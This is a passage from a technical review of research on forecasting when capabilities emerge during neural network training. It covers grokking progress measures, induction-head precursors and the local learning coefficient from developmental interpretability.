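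This led Varma and colleagues to predict two behaviours that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported, and they observed both in experiments. In ungrokking, a network that has already generalised loses that ability when training continues on a dataset well below the critical size. In semi-grokking, a network trained on a dataset near the critical size improves late but only partly, reaching a test accuracy of 83% in their example.

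Nanda and colleagues saw a similar dependence on the amount of training data in modular addition. Networks trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. Those trained on 30% to 50% grokked, and those trained on 60% or more generalised without a delay.

The theory is more useful for predicting whether a transition will happen than when. It implies that the critical dataset size is the same for any nonzero weight decay, although the strength of the decay can still change how long the transition takes. Semi-grokking also complicates forecasts, because a network can show internal signs of forming a generalising circuit and still not become reliable.

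*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) instead attributes grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the weight norm. Training loss is low at any sufficiently large norm, whereas test loss is low only within a certain range. A network that starts with overly large weights can therefore fit its training data first and generalise only later, as its norm shrinks. Using this explanation, Liu and colleagues induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. The weight norm would be a convenient progress measure because computing it doesn't require understanding the circuit, but a later experiment on parity shows that it does not always change early.

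### Computing the measures during a run

The long lead in modular addition was visible only in hindsight, as is usual for measures derived from a finished circuit. Nanda and colleagues identified the five key frequencies from the fully trained network, so at epoch 1,400 nobody could have known which frequencies to keep or remove.

The frequencies a network uses differ between seeds. The main network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, while another, trained the same way from a different seed, used 2, 9, 19 and 31. Restricted loss calculated with frequencies from an earlier run would therefore miss the circuit that was forming.

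Nanda and colleagues mention a way to calculate excluded loss without information from the end of the run. Frequencies k and 113 − k are equivalent, so there are only 56 distinct ones. A researcher can remove each in turn, calculate the excluded loss, and take the largest value. Nanda and colleagues report that the resulting curves look broadly similar to the originals. The method still requires knowing that networks solve this task with sines and cosines, which they learned by analyzing finished networks. It could therefore work on a new run of a familiar task but not on a new capability.

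Nanda and colleagues can see excluded loss rising during training, but they acknowledge that they have no general criterion for when the transition will happen. They have no counterpart to the law that lets physicists extrapolate a magnet's susceptibility to find its critical temperature.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, consider measures based on Fourier analysis too complex to be practical. They propose a simpler one, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers:

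MED = (1/p) × Σ ‖φ(i + 1) − φ(i)‖

Here φ(i) is the embedding of the number i, p is the modulus, and the sum runs over all p numbers, with the last followed by the first. Calculating this quantity doesn't require knowing the key frequencies. Gu and colleagues present its almost identical change to the test loss as a success, but this means it gives no earlier warning than the test loss.

### A task with almost no lead

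*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tests the existing measures on a different task, which avoids the problem of hindsight. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 47 and must decide whether they have the same parity (both odd or both even). The correct answers form a checkerboard when laid out in a 48 × 48 table. Researchers know this pattern before training begins, so they could calculate restricted loss at any checkpoint without waiting for the finished network.

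To do so, they arranged the network's logits in the same table and measured how strongly the logits matched the checkerboard. They then computed restricted loss from only the matching component and the overall average, and excluded loss from everything except the matching component.

In the four runs they examined, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss did. They recorded the test results every 25 epochs at this stage, so the lead was about two readings. For comparison, the runs in their main experiment took at least 5,000 epochs to go from fitting the training data to reaching 60% test accuracy. Excluded loss gave no earlier warning, because it kept falling during the plateau and rose only around the time the network generalised.

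Lin and Wang also adapted the approach of Barak and colleagues. The distance between the current and initial weights levelled off early in training. The share of the last hidden layer's activity that matched the checkerboard stayed near zero until the network was about to generalise. The weight norm did no better. It stayed within about 4% of its starting value during the plateau and declined steadily only when the test loss began to improve.

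The warning time that a fall in restricted loss gives can therefore differ greatly between grokking tasks. An estimate based on modular addition would have been far too long for parity matching.

### Testing the run with weight-decay pulses

Lin and Wang did find something that changed earlier, by disturbing the training instead of only measuring checkpoints. They saved the complete state of a run, made copies, and changed the weight decay in each copy for 500 epochs. They then restored the original setting and let each copy continue. The result they recorded was how much earlier or later the copy reached a given test accuracy than the undisturbed run:

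ΔT = T(with pulse) − T(without pulse)

A negative ΔT means that the pulse made the model generalise earlier. Every 25 epochs along the plateau, they tried ten pulses, five that increased weight decay by 0.05 to 0.25 and five that reduced it by the same amounts. On parity matching, where weight decay was normally 5.0, these were changes of 1% to 5%.

In one parity-matching run, early pulses that raised or lowered weight decay shifted when the network generalised, but in no consistent order. Starting between about epochs 5,000 and 5,500, larger increases led to earlier generalisation and larger reductions to later generalisation, and this pattern persisted. Test accuracy was still at chance when the pattern began, and the undisturbed run did not reach 95% until about epoch 9,600. The ordering began an estimated 4,000 epochs before the network reached 90% test accuracy on this task.

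They found similar patterns in sparse parity and in addition modulo 67. The full experiment covered 70 baseline runs and 239,260 disturbed copies. In another setup, they varied a different penalty on the weights. Increasing it before generalisation was visible also sped up generalisation, but the size of the effect became ordered only shortly before the network generalised.

Lin and Wang also tested whether the pulses changed which solution the network reached. They took disturbed and undisturbed networks at the point where each first reached 95% test accuracy, gradually blended the weights of one into the other, and checked whether the test loss rose along the way. For early pulses it often did, which suggests that the networks had reached separate solutions. For later pulses the rise shrank towards zero, but the effect on timing remained. They interpret this to mean that the network settles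 into a path towards one group of solutions, and that weight decay then mainly determines how fast it moves along that path.

The experiment cannot give early warning of the transition, even though the ordering exists thousands of epochs beforehand. The result of a pulse at epoch 5,000 is a change in the date of generalisation, so the researcher has to train the copies until they generalise to measure it. By then, an undisturbed copy would have shown the date directly.

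It also takes a lot of computation. In the example run, testing a single starting point at epoch 5,000 means training ten copies for about 4,600 epochs each, which adds up to nearly five times the length of the original run. The full map for that run used 3,310 copies. Even if each had stopped at the epoch when the original run reached 95%, together they would have needed about 17 million epochs, more than 1,700 times as many as the original run.

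The choice of runs limits what the experiment can show about false alarms. For parity matching, Lin and Wang trained 1,000 networks, of which 177 ended with at least 95% test accuracy. Of those, 105 also had a long plateau and a sharp rise, and they used the first 30. For sparse parity, similar screening left 24 of 508 networks. They did not screen the 16 modular addition networks this way. ΔT is also undefined for a run that never generalises, so the experiment cannot show whether the same internal change sometimes occurs without a transition.

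The pulse test may help prediction mainly by showing where to look for a new measure. If training responds differently to the same pulse at epochs 4,000 and 6,000, the state of the run must have changed in between, even though the existing measures barely change. A quantity that revealed this change in a single checkpoint would eliminate most of the computation the test requires.

### From complete circuits to partial ones

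Nanda and colleagues did considerable manual work to understand one circuit in a one-layer network trained on one task. A language model has many more circuits, and several may contribute to the same answer. Its training also differs from the standard grokking experiment in dataset size, weight decay strength and the number of passes over the data. According to Barez and colleagues, no study has shown that the quantitative results on grokking carry over directly to large-scale pretraining, although language models have shown some similar behaviour.

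Nanda and colleagues were unsure whether anyone could reverse-engineer most of a large model. They thought it more plausible that researchers would understand a mechanism fully in a small model and use that knowledge to track recognisable parts of it in a larger one. Their example was induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues had used in this way to study how language models learn to use their context.

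## Measuring circuit parts that form before the capability

A precursor is an internal structure that forms before the capability it later supports. Researchers can look for precursors in language models because they only need to understand one circuit, not the whole network. The circuit they have studied most contains induction heads.

### The induction circuit

Suppose a text contains the token A followed by B, and A appears again later. The induction circuit predicts that B will follow again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers do this:

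1. The previous-token head copies information from each token into the next one, which marks B as a token that came after A.
2. At the second A, the induction head searches for a token marked as coming after A, and finds B.
3. The induction head copies B, which raises B's logit for the next token.

The same rule works for any A and B, even a pair that never occurred in the training data. It normally requires two layers, because how much a head attends from one position to another depends only on what those two positions contain. B's position contains no information about the A before it until a head in the earlier layer puts it there.

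Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this description in a comment published with the paper. In small two-layer models, his team replaced the attention of the previous-token head with perfect attention to the previous token, which preserved 99% of the head's contribution to reducing the loss. A similarly idealised induction head preserved only about 65%, or 75% if it could also match two tokens in a row. The description is therefore almost exact for the previous-token head but only approximate for the induction head.

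Some models implement the circuit differently. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that in GPT-2 an earlier head finds the first A and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after it. A monitor that checked only for previous-token heads could miss this kind of circuit.

### Scoring the circuit and the capability

The prefix-matching score measures how strongly a head attends to the token that induction would predict. Researchers give the model a block of n random tokens followed by an exact copy of the block. The token at position n + i is then the same as the token at position i, so an induction head should attend to position i + 1. The score is the average attention it pays there:

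S = (1/n) × Σ A(n + i → i + 1)

Here A(s → t) is the share of attention that the head gives to position t when it processes position s, and the sum runs from i = 1 to n. A perfect induction head scores 1. With a block of 50 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly over all positions so far would score about 0.014. Because the tokens are random, a head can't score well by relying on which words usually occur together. Olsson and colleagues used a version with 25 tokens repeated four times.

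The score has the same definition for transformers of any shape, so researchers can use it to compare models of different sizes. It is also easy to compute in larger models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, score at least 0.3, and that some score as high as 0.98.

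A high prefix-matching score shows that a head attends to the right token, but an induction head must also copy that token by raising its logit. Olsson and colleagues found that a few heads in their models with more than 16 layers scored well on prefix matching but lowered the logit of the token they attended to. They therefore used a separate score for copying.

For the capability itself, they used the long-context measure described earlier, which they call the in-context learning score:

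in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

The more negative the score, the more the model benefits from the extra context.

### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, including a series from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the gap between the losses at positions 50 and 500 was below 0.15 nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms) until about 2.5 billion training tokens, then grew to roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion. At that gap, a model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. In the smallest models, the gap grew somewhat earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens.

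Prefix-matching scores jumped in the same window, and the training loss curve had a small bump, the only place where it was not convex. One-layer models formed no induction heads, had no bump, and gained little from long context.

The changes in individual predictions also match the circuit's behavior. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions from before and after the window, using the opening of a Harry Potter novel. The later model was better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times in the passage. It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

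This is strong evidence that the circuit and the capability are related, but it does not show that the circuit appears first. The researchers saved checkpoints of the small models about every 50 million tokens, often enough to follow the transition closely. For the larger series, they saved a checkpoint only each time the number of training steps doubled. In most of those models, consecutive checkpoints fell at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lay inside the window. Checkpoints this far apart could hardly have shown the circuit forming first, even if it formed a billion tokens before the capability.

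After the transition, the in-context learning score stays near 0.4 for the rest of training, and it is about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. The score therefore works well for dating this transition but is a weak indicator of how capable the model becomes later. Olsson and colleagues caution that a constant score does not prove the mechanism behind it stays the same.

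### Changing when the circuit can form

Two structures can appear together because one causes the other or because both depend on something else. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model might first learn to combine the work of different layers during the window when induction heads form. That ability could produce induction heads and, separately, other mechanisms that use context.

The researchers first tested the connection between induction heads and in-context learning by ablation. In small models without the feed-forward layers that usually sit between attention layers, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with those layers, the evidence was only suggestive. The researchers did not run the ablations on the larger series because doing so would have taken too much compute.

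Their main ablation method also can't show how important a precursor is. It removes a head's output but keeps every later head's attention pattern as it was before the removal. The previous-token head matters to the circuit because its output determines where the induction head attends, and this method leaves that effect in place.

A second experiment changed whether and when the circuit could form. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. In the "smeared key" models, each head could mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

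new key at j = σ(α) × key at j + (1 − σ(α)) × key at (j − 1)

The model learns α during training, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is close to 0, B's position has A's key. The second A can then attend to B directly, without a previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction.

With smeared keys, one-layer models developed the in-context learning they otherwise lacked, and two-layer models developed it earlier. Olsson and colleagues say larger models did too, but present smeared-key results only for one and two layers.

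Ablating a head in a finished model shows that the model now depends on it, but not that the ability arose because the head formed. The head might have taken over a function that another part used to perform. Barez and colleagues point out that the smeared key provides evidence that the head's formation led to the ability, because it makes the circuit easier to build and the ability then arrives sooner. It also weakens the alternative explanation for small models, since the attention layer in a one-layer model has no other attention layer to combine with.

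The experiment does not rule out that other mechanisms contribute in large models. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. The experiment also doesn't measure false alarms, in which an early part of the circuit forms but the capability doesn't follow. For example, an ordinary one-layer model could in principle form a previous-token head, but it could never form the rest of the circuit.

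### Gradual parts and a sudden whole

If the parts of a circuit grow gradually while the capability jumps, measuring the parts might give some warning. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) looked for such parts in a two-layer transformer with eight heads in its second layer. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of one of the two characters. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model had to find the matching image and copy its label.

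Accuracy first levelled off at 50%, when the model had learned to choose between the two labels in the context but not which one was right. It then rose abruptly to 99.99%. Singh and colleagues measured each second-layer head by its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. All eight became induction heads to some degree. With only the strongest, Head 3, switched on in that layer, the model reached 98% accuracy. It also reached about 98% with Head 3 switched off and the other seven on.

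Removing any single weaker head made almost no difference, so a researcher who tested heads one at a time could wrongly conclude that most were irrelevant. Tracking one head would also be unreliable, because the first layer had three previous-token heads, each of which could support at least one of the strongest induction heads. A measure of this circuit should therefore combine heads instead of relying on one pair.

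Barez and colleagues cite this work as a case in which many gradual contributions add up to a sharp change, but addition can't be the full explanation. When Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one second-layer head, it still went through an abrupt transition, though later, whichever head they chose.

Singh and colleagues instead suggest that the jump comes from an interaction between three parts that each develop smoothly. They reached this conclusion by clamping, or fixing chosen activations throughout training to see how the rest of the circuit develops. One of the three parts copies the label to the output, a step that earlier researchers had mostly assumed was easy.

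A simple calculation shows why such an interaction can look abrupt. If the circuit's strength were the product of the strengths of three parts, it would be at an eighth of its full strength when each part was at half, and at about half when each part was at 80%. Measuring the parts separately would show them growing while the circuit was still too weak to affect the answers.

But the warning may be short if the parts are useful only together. Singh and colleagues presume that neither a previous-token head nor an induction head lowers the loss much on its own. Training would then do little to complete one head before the other starts to work, unless the first also helps with something else.

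Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simpler model mathematically. They assumed that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction. Under these conditions, they proved that 19 numbers describe the entire course of training, however large the model is. In experiments, only three of the 19 became large:

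- The first makes each label attend to the item before it.
- The second makes the final item attend to the matching label.
- The third sends that label to the output.

Together these make an induction head. When the researchers allowed only these three numbers to change, the circuit formed at about the same time or slightly earlier. They also proved that the three always emerge in the same order and that the total time grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would take about four times as long.

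The fixed order supports using an early part to predict a later one, but the proof applies only to a simplified model where just these three numbers can change. The dependence on context length weakens the case for internal measures, because a developer chooses the context length before training and can use it in a forecast without looking inside the model.

Competing solutions can also change when a capability appears. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* trained transformers on sequences in which each token depends on the one before, with different probabilities in every sequence. The models first predicted all tokens with equal probability, then relied on how often each token had appeared in the context, and finally switched rapidly to relying on how often each token had followed the current one. The paper found evidence that the simpler solution delays the better one. The time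 between a precursor and a capability could therefore depend on what else the model can learn from its data.

### Grammar and facts

In two other cases, the internal structure appears to come before the capability, instead of arriving with it.

Chen and colleagues (2024) studied masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. The precursor they examined was syntactic attention structure, in which attention heads attend along grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its subject. According to Barez and colleagues, this structure emerged during a sharp drop in the training loss, and accuracy on a grammar benchmark improved only afterwards. Chen and colleagues found that suppressing the structure delayed the improvement.

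This intervention complements the smeared key because it makes a structure harder to build, and the capability then arrives later. Singh and colleagues describe it as acting mainly through a penalty added to the training loss, which might also slow learning in other ways. The delay is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that the grammatical ability depends on the attention structure. The early sign is also partly external, since the drop in loss would already alert a developer that something had changed, but the attention pattern adds information about what kind of ability might follow.

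Zucchet and colleagues (2025) studied how language models learn facts. Barez and colleagues report that performance reached a plateau, during which the model formed circuits that use attention to recall facts, and then improved rapidly. Circuits that form during a plateau are closer to what a forecaster needs, because the model's behaviour at that stage gives little indication that anything is about to change. In a separate 2025 study, Zucchet and colleagues found that sparse attention, where a head concentrates on a few tokens, also emerges abruptly and depends on how much the training data repeats. A change in the data could therefore shift the timing of a transition that relies on sparse attention.

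Barez and colleagues cite the syntax and recall studies as evidence that an internal structure can give some advance warning of a capability, but they stress that nearly all such evidence is retrospective. To use either structure as a warning, researchers would need to know how strong it must become, how long the capability then takes to appear, and how much this varies between seeds. Suppressing a precursor also can't show how often it would form without the capability following.

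The order of events can also be misleading when many things change at once. Barez and colleagues cite work by Aoyama and Wilcox, who found that induction heads and heads with syntactic attention patterns can specialise in the same stretch of training. A syntactic score might then rise before an unrelated capability only because both develop during that period.

### When the precursor belongs to another capability

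Copying explains in-context learning only when the answer is already in the context. If a prompt lists several countries with their capitals and ends with a country not on the list, the model has to infer the task from the examples and supply the capital from what it learned in training.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, studied a small version of this problem. They trained a two-layer transformer on three tasks, each with its own labels for the same items. The model saw four labelled examples from one task and then had to label a new item. It passed through three circuits:

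| Circuit | What the model uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-context | The new item only | 30–40% |
| Semi-context | The new item and the labels in the examples | About 75% |
| Full-context | Each example's item and label together | 100% |

The second circuit can improve accuracy by elimination. In a simplified version with two tasks, every item has two possible labels. If one of them already appears in the context as the label of another item, it can't be the answer. With four examples and K kinds of item, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1). With nine kinds, it happens half the time, and guessing otherwise gives an overall accuracy of 75%.

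Minegishi and colleagues measured each circuit by the attention between the relevant positions. These measures changed at the same time as accuracy, so they could be used to identify a transition but not to predict it. With several attention heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly but the circuits still changed abruptly, so internal measures can reveal transitions that don't show up in a smooth accuracy curve.

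In full-sized language models, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. To find the latter, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, which makes the task hard to recognise. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task. The head's score is the resulting change in the model's output for the correct answer y:

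function-vector score = output for y with the replacement − output for y without it

If the replacement raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.25, for example, the score for that prompt is 0.15.

Yin and Steinhardt examined 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. The two scores were still correlated, and heads that ranked high on one usually ranked fairly high on the other.

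This correlation affects ablation results. When the researchers removed induction heads regardless of whether they also acted as function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy (accuracy on tasks taught by a few examples in the prompt, here ten) fell more than when they removed random heads. But in models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads did no more damage than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads still caused a large loss. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model, and the difference between them grew with model size.

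Yin and Steinhardt attribute much of their disagreement with Olsson and colleagues to what each paper measured. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the gap between the losses at tokens 50 and 500 more than removing function-vector heads did, although the two effects were closer in larger models. Removing function-vector heads had the larger effect on few-shot accuracy. Both papers call the ability they measured in-context learning, but a precursor of the change in the loss gap may not be a precursor of few-shot accuracy.

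Olsson and colleagues had reason to expect induction heads to do more than copy. In their 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that copied random sequences and also helped with translation or matched abstract patterns. One of these heads placed about 65% of its attention on examples of the correct category. However, these few examples don't establish how much of the model's few-shot ability depends on such heads.

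Training histories suggest that induction heads may still be indirectly connected to few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads emerge before function-vector heads and that many later turn into them, while the reverse never happens. They speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. In their example head, the induction score rises early in training, then falls as the function-vector score grows. Anyone using the induction score to monitor few-shot learning could mistake that fall for a loss of the ability.

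## Measuring loss-landscape geometry when the circuit is unknown

Developmental interpretability is a research programme that studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Its researchers want measures they can use without knowing which circuit to look for. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, present their approach as an "unsupervised" alternative to the progress measures of Barak and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues. They argue that both approaches can reveal changes that don't show in the loss curve, but that theirs can be used without first understanding the mechanism or defining a new measure for each task. They concede that someone still has to work out what a detected change means.

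The local learning coefficient is a measure from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different settings of the weights can produce the same outputs, as they can in neural networks. A researcher using it measures how freely the weights can move before the loss rises, instead of looking for a circuit.

### Volume near a minimum

The loss landscape is the loss viewed as a function of all the weights. Take a minimum of this landscape and collect all the nearby settings whose loss is at most ε above it. They fill some volume V(ε), which shrinks as ε does. For small ε,

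V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. (In some landscapes the formula has an extra logarithmic factor.)

With a single weight w, the volume is a length. If the loss is w², it stays below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, so the length is 2ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, w must be between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4.

| Allowed loss ε | Length for w² | Length for w⁴ |
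|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Each time ε falls by a factor of 100, the length for w² falls by a factor of 10 and the length for w⁴ by only about 3.2. The w⁴ landscape has a lower coefficient and is more degenerate, meaning that the weight can vary more freely near the minimum.

The coefficient differs from curvature, the usual measure of how sharp a minimum is. A loss of 100w² is a hundred times as curved as w², but the interval where it is below ε has length 0.2ε^(1/2), so λ is still 1/2. When the loss is a sum of terms like these, each in a different weight, their coefficients add. A loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. Two weights that affect the loss only through their sum count as one, because an increase in one can cancel a decrease in the other. The coefficient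 is therefore somewhat like half the number of weights the model effectively uses.

### Why a transition might change the coefficient

The theory describes Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities with each new example. After n examples, most of the probability is in the region of weights with the lowest free energy F, which is approximately

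F = n × loss + λ × log n

The first term favours accurate solutions and the second favours degenerate ones. The first grows faster, so the solution with the lowest free energy can change as examples accumulate. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 30, while solution B has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 50. At 10,000 examples, B's lower loss lowers its free energy by 100 units relative to A's, but its higher coefficient raises it by 184, so A has the lower free energy. At 40,000 examples, the two effects are 400 and 212, so B has the lower free energy. The switch comes at about 19,800 examples, where the coefficient of the favoured solution jumps from 30 to 50.

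To forecast a switch with this law, a researcher needs the loss and coefficient of both solutions, but can measure only solution A beforehand. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, also stresses that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and does not apply directly to gradient descent, the method that trains language models. The analogy between the two has some experimental support. Hoogland and colleagues cite work by Zhongtian Chen and colleagues on small autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input. Under both kinds of learning, the networks switched abruptly from one way of encoding the data to another, and the estimated coefficient changed suddenly when they did.

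### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues devised an estimator that makes small random changes to the trained weights w* and averages the resulting loss:

estimate = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

The sampler takes small steps, each combining a move that lowers the loss, a pull back towards w*, and random noise. The inverse temperature β scales the move that lowers the loss, and the localisation strength γ scales the pull.

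The two one-weight examples show why this works. Without the pull towards w*, the sampler visits each w with probability proportional to exp(−nβ × loss). For a loss of w², this distribution is a bell curve and the average loss is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. For w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4.

With localisation strength γ, the pull changes the estimate for w² from 1/2 to nβ/(2nβ + γ). If γ equals 2nβ, the result is 1/4, and a researcher could mistake an ordinary quadratic direction for a degenerate one. If γ is too small, the sampler can move to a region with lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative. Hoogland and colleagues also report that the estimate explodes when the gradient term is too large and does not settle within the run when the steps are too small. Settings that work at the end of training can also fail at earlier checkpoints.

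Sampling for the two-layer language model used 20 chains of 200 steps, with 100 text sequences per step, or 400,000 sequences per checkpoint. It used nβ = 100/log 100 ≈ 21.7. The mathematical definition concerns vanishingly small increases in loss, which would require a much larger nβ.

The definition also assumes that w* is a minimum of the loss, but a network partway through training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates throughout training when the localisation was strong enough, and they call the explanation an open problem. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues add in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) that nobody knows the true coefficient of a transformer. They trust the estimates to rank the parts of a network correctly but do not guarantee the values.

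### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of two models. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and no feed-forward layers. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to do linear regression in context. Each sequence gave it example inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule, and it had to predict the output for a new input.

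They divided each run at plateaus in the coefficient's curve. To find these, they smoothed the curve and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step. A boundary is a point where the slope is zero, or where it comes closest to zero and falls below a chosen tolerance. They then looked for changes in behaviour and structure within each stage. For the language model they found:

| Stage | Training steps | Change found |
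|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Learns which token usually follows the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Begins to use token positions and learns common short sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | None |

In its first stage, the regression model learned the best prediction it could make without the context. In its second, from step 1,000 to step 40,000, it learned to use the context. During the third and fourth stages, it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on unusually large inputs, and many of the weights in its final normalisation layer shrank to zero. The researchers found no significant change in the fifth stage. Eight of the ten stages therefore coincided with a recognisable change.

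The match is evidence that the coefficient responds to real changes in a network, but the boundaries also depend on the researcher's choices. Hoogland and colleagues list checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance and whether the time axis is logarithmic. Once these are fixed, a program can find the boundaries without further judgement. A researcher in the middle of a run would still have to wait for later checkpoints to confirm that the curve had levelled off or turned.

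The stages were fairly consistent across seeds. All five language-model runs went through LM1 to LM4, although LM5 split into further stages in three of them. All five regression runs had the same five stages. The first two of the four regression boundaries were also clearly visible in the loss, so finding them did not require the coefficient. The language model's boundaries were harder to see in the loss.

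Two observations from the language model are relevant to early warning. During LM2, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to exchange information before the researchers could measure any corresponding change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. But they found this with a separate score for pairs of heads, and they knew from the later circuit which pairs mattered. The coefficient itself fell during LM3, before the main rise of the induction heads in LM4. If that fall always came first, it could give about 2,000 steps of warning. Testing this would require runs in which induction heads are prevented from forming, to see whether the coefficient falls anyway.

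The fall in the coefficient also doesn't fit the usual account of a Bayesian transition, in which the coefficient rises as the loss falls, as in the example with solutions A and B. A solution with the same loss and a lower coefficient would also have lower free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that these simplifying stages still lack a full explanation.

### Coefficients for single heads and chosen data

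A coefficient for the whole model cannot show where a change occurs, so Wang and colleagues refined it in two ways, using the same kind of two-layer language model. The weight-refined coefficient varies only one component, such as an attention head, and keeps all other weights fixed. The data-refined coefficient replaces the training text with other data, such as computer code.

The heads' weight-refined curves started out similar, then diverged. When the researchers grouped the curves automatically by shape, the groups matched the head types they had identified by other means. Induction heads and other heads that follow a simple rule ended with low coefficients, while heads that had memorised many common token sequences ended with high ones. A researcher could use these patterns to guess what a new head was becoming, but the patterns came from comparing the curves with heads of known type.

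The model's two induction heads had almost identical coefficients on the training text at the end of the run, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head would specialise in patterns common in code. When they ablated each head in turn, the predictions that worsened most without this one involved more punctuation and special characters. This successful prediction was about what an existing head does, not about a capability that had yet to appear.

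Wang and colleagues also measured the coefficient on data generated by a smaller, one-layer transformer. Such a model can learn only fairly simple token sequences, so this coefficient reflects how much a head contributes to predicting those. From LM3 onwards, it fell in several first-layer heads that had memorised sequences, while it initially rose in second-layer heads. They took this as a sign that heads in the two layers had begun to work together to predict more complex sequences, and found support for such a circuit with other methods. They had used the coefficient to find a mechanism that nobody had described before, which is the strongest evidence that these measures can work without prior knowledge of the circuit.

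### Susceptibilities

Researchers have adapted susceptibility, a magnet's response to a small outside field, to measure how each part of a network is involved in predicting each token. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, define it as a covariance:

susceptibility = −Cov(change in total loss, loss on one token − total loss)

Researchers estimate the susceptibility of one component, such as an attention head, by sampling small changes to its weights. If the changes that hurt the model overall also make a particular token much less likely, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict that token. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head hinders that prediction.

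The 3-million-parameter model has 16 heads, so each token in its context gets a list of 16 susceptibilities. At each of four checkpoints, the researchers drew a map in which tokens with similar lists lie close together. At step 900, a single direction accounted for 98.8% of the variation in the lists, mostly because all the heads tended to respond in the same way. By the end of training, its share had fallen to 95.2%, and the map had separate regions for different kinds of token.

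Tokens that the model could predict by induction moved away from the others on the map as the induction circuit formed. Spaces, line breaks and similar tokens grew out of the main body of the map into what the researchers call a "spacing fin", which they associate with a previously unnoticed mechanism for counting such tokens. Three other seeds gave similar maps.

The maps can show that new structure is forming without anyone specifying a circuit, and the tokens involved give a clue to its purpose. But they show only what has already formed. A known law links the magnet's susceptibility to a coming transition, but no such law is known for language models. *Patterning* (2026) proposes using susceptibilities instead to link the training data to the structures that form in response.

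### Models with billions of parameters

The stage results come from very small networks, but Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the coefficient at successive checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They had no true values to compare with their estimates, so they used compression as a check. In theory, a more degenerate model should tolerate coarser rounding of its weights. They measured how many distinct values the weights needed to keep the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over much of training, this number increased linearly with the estimated coefficient, and the fit explained 98% of the variation.

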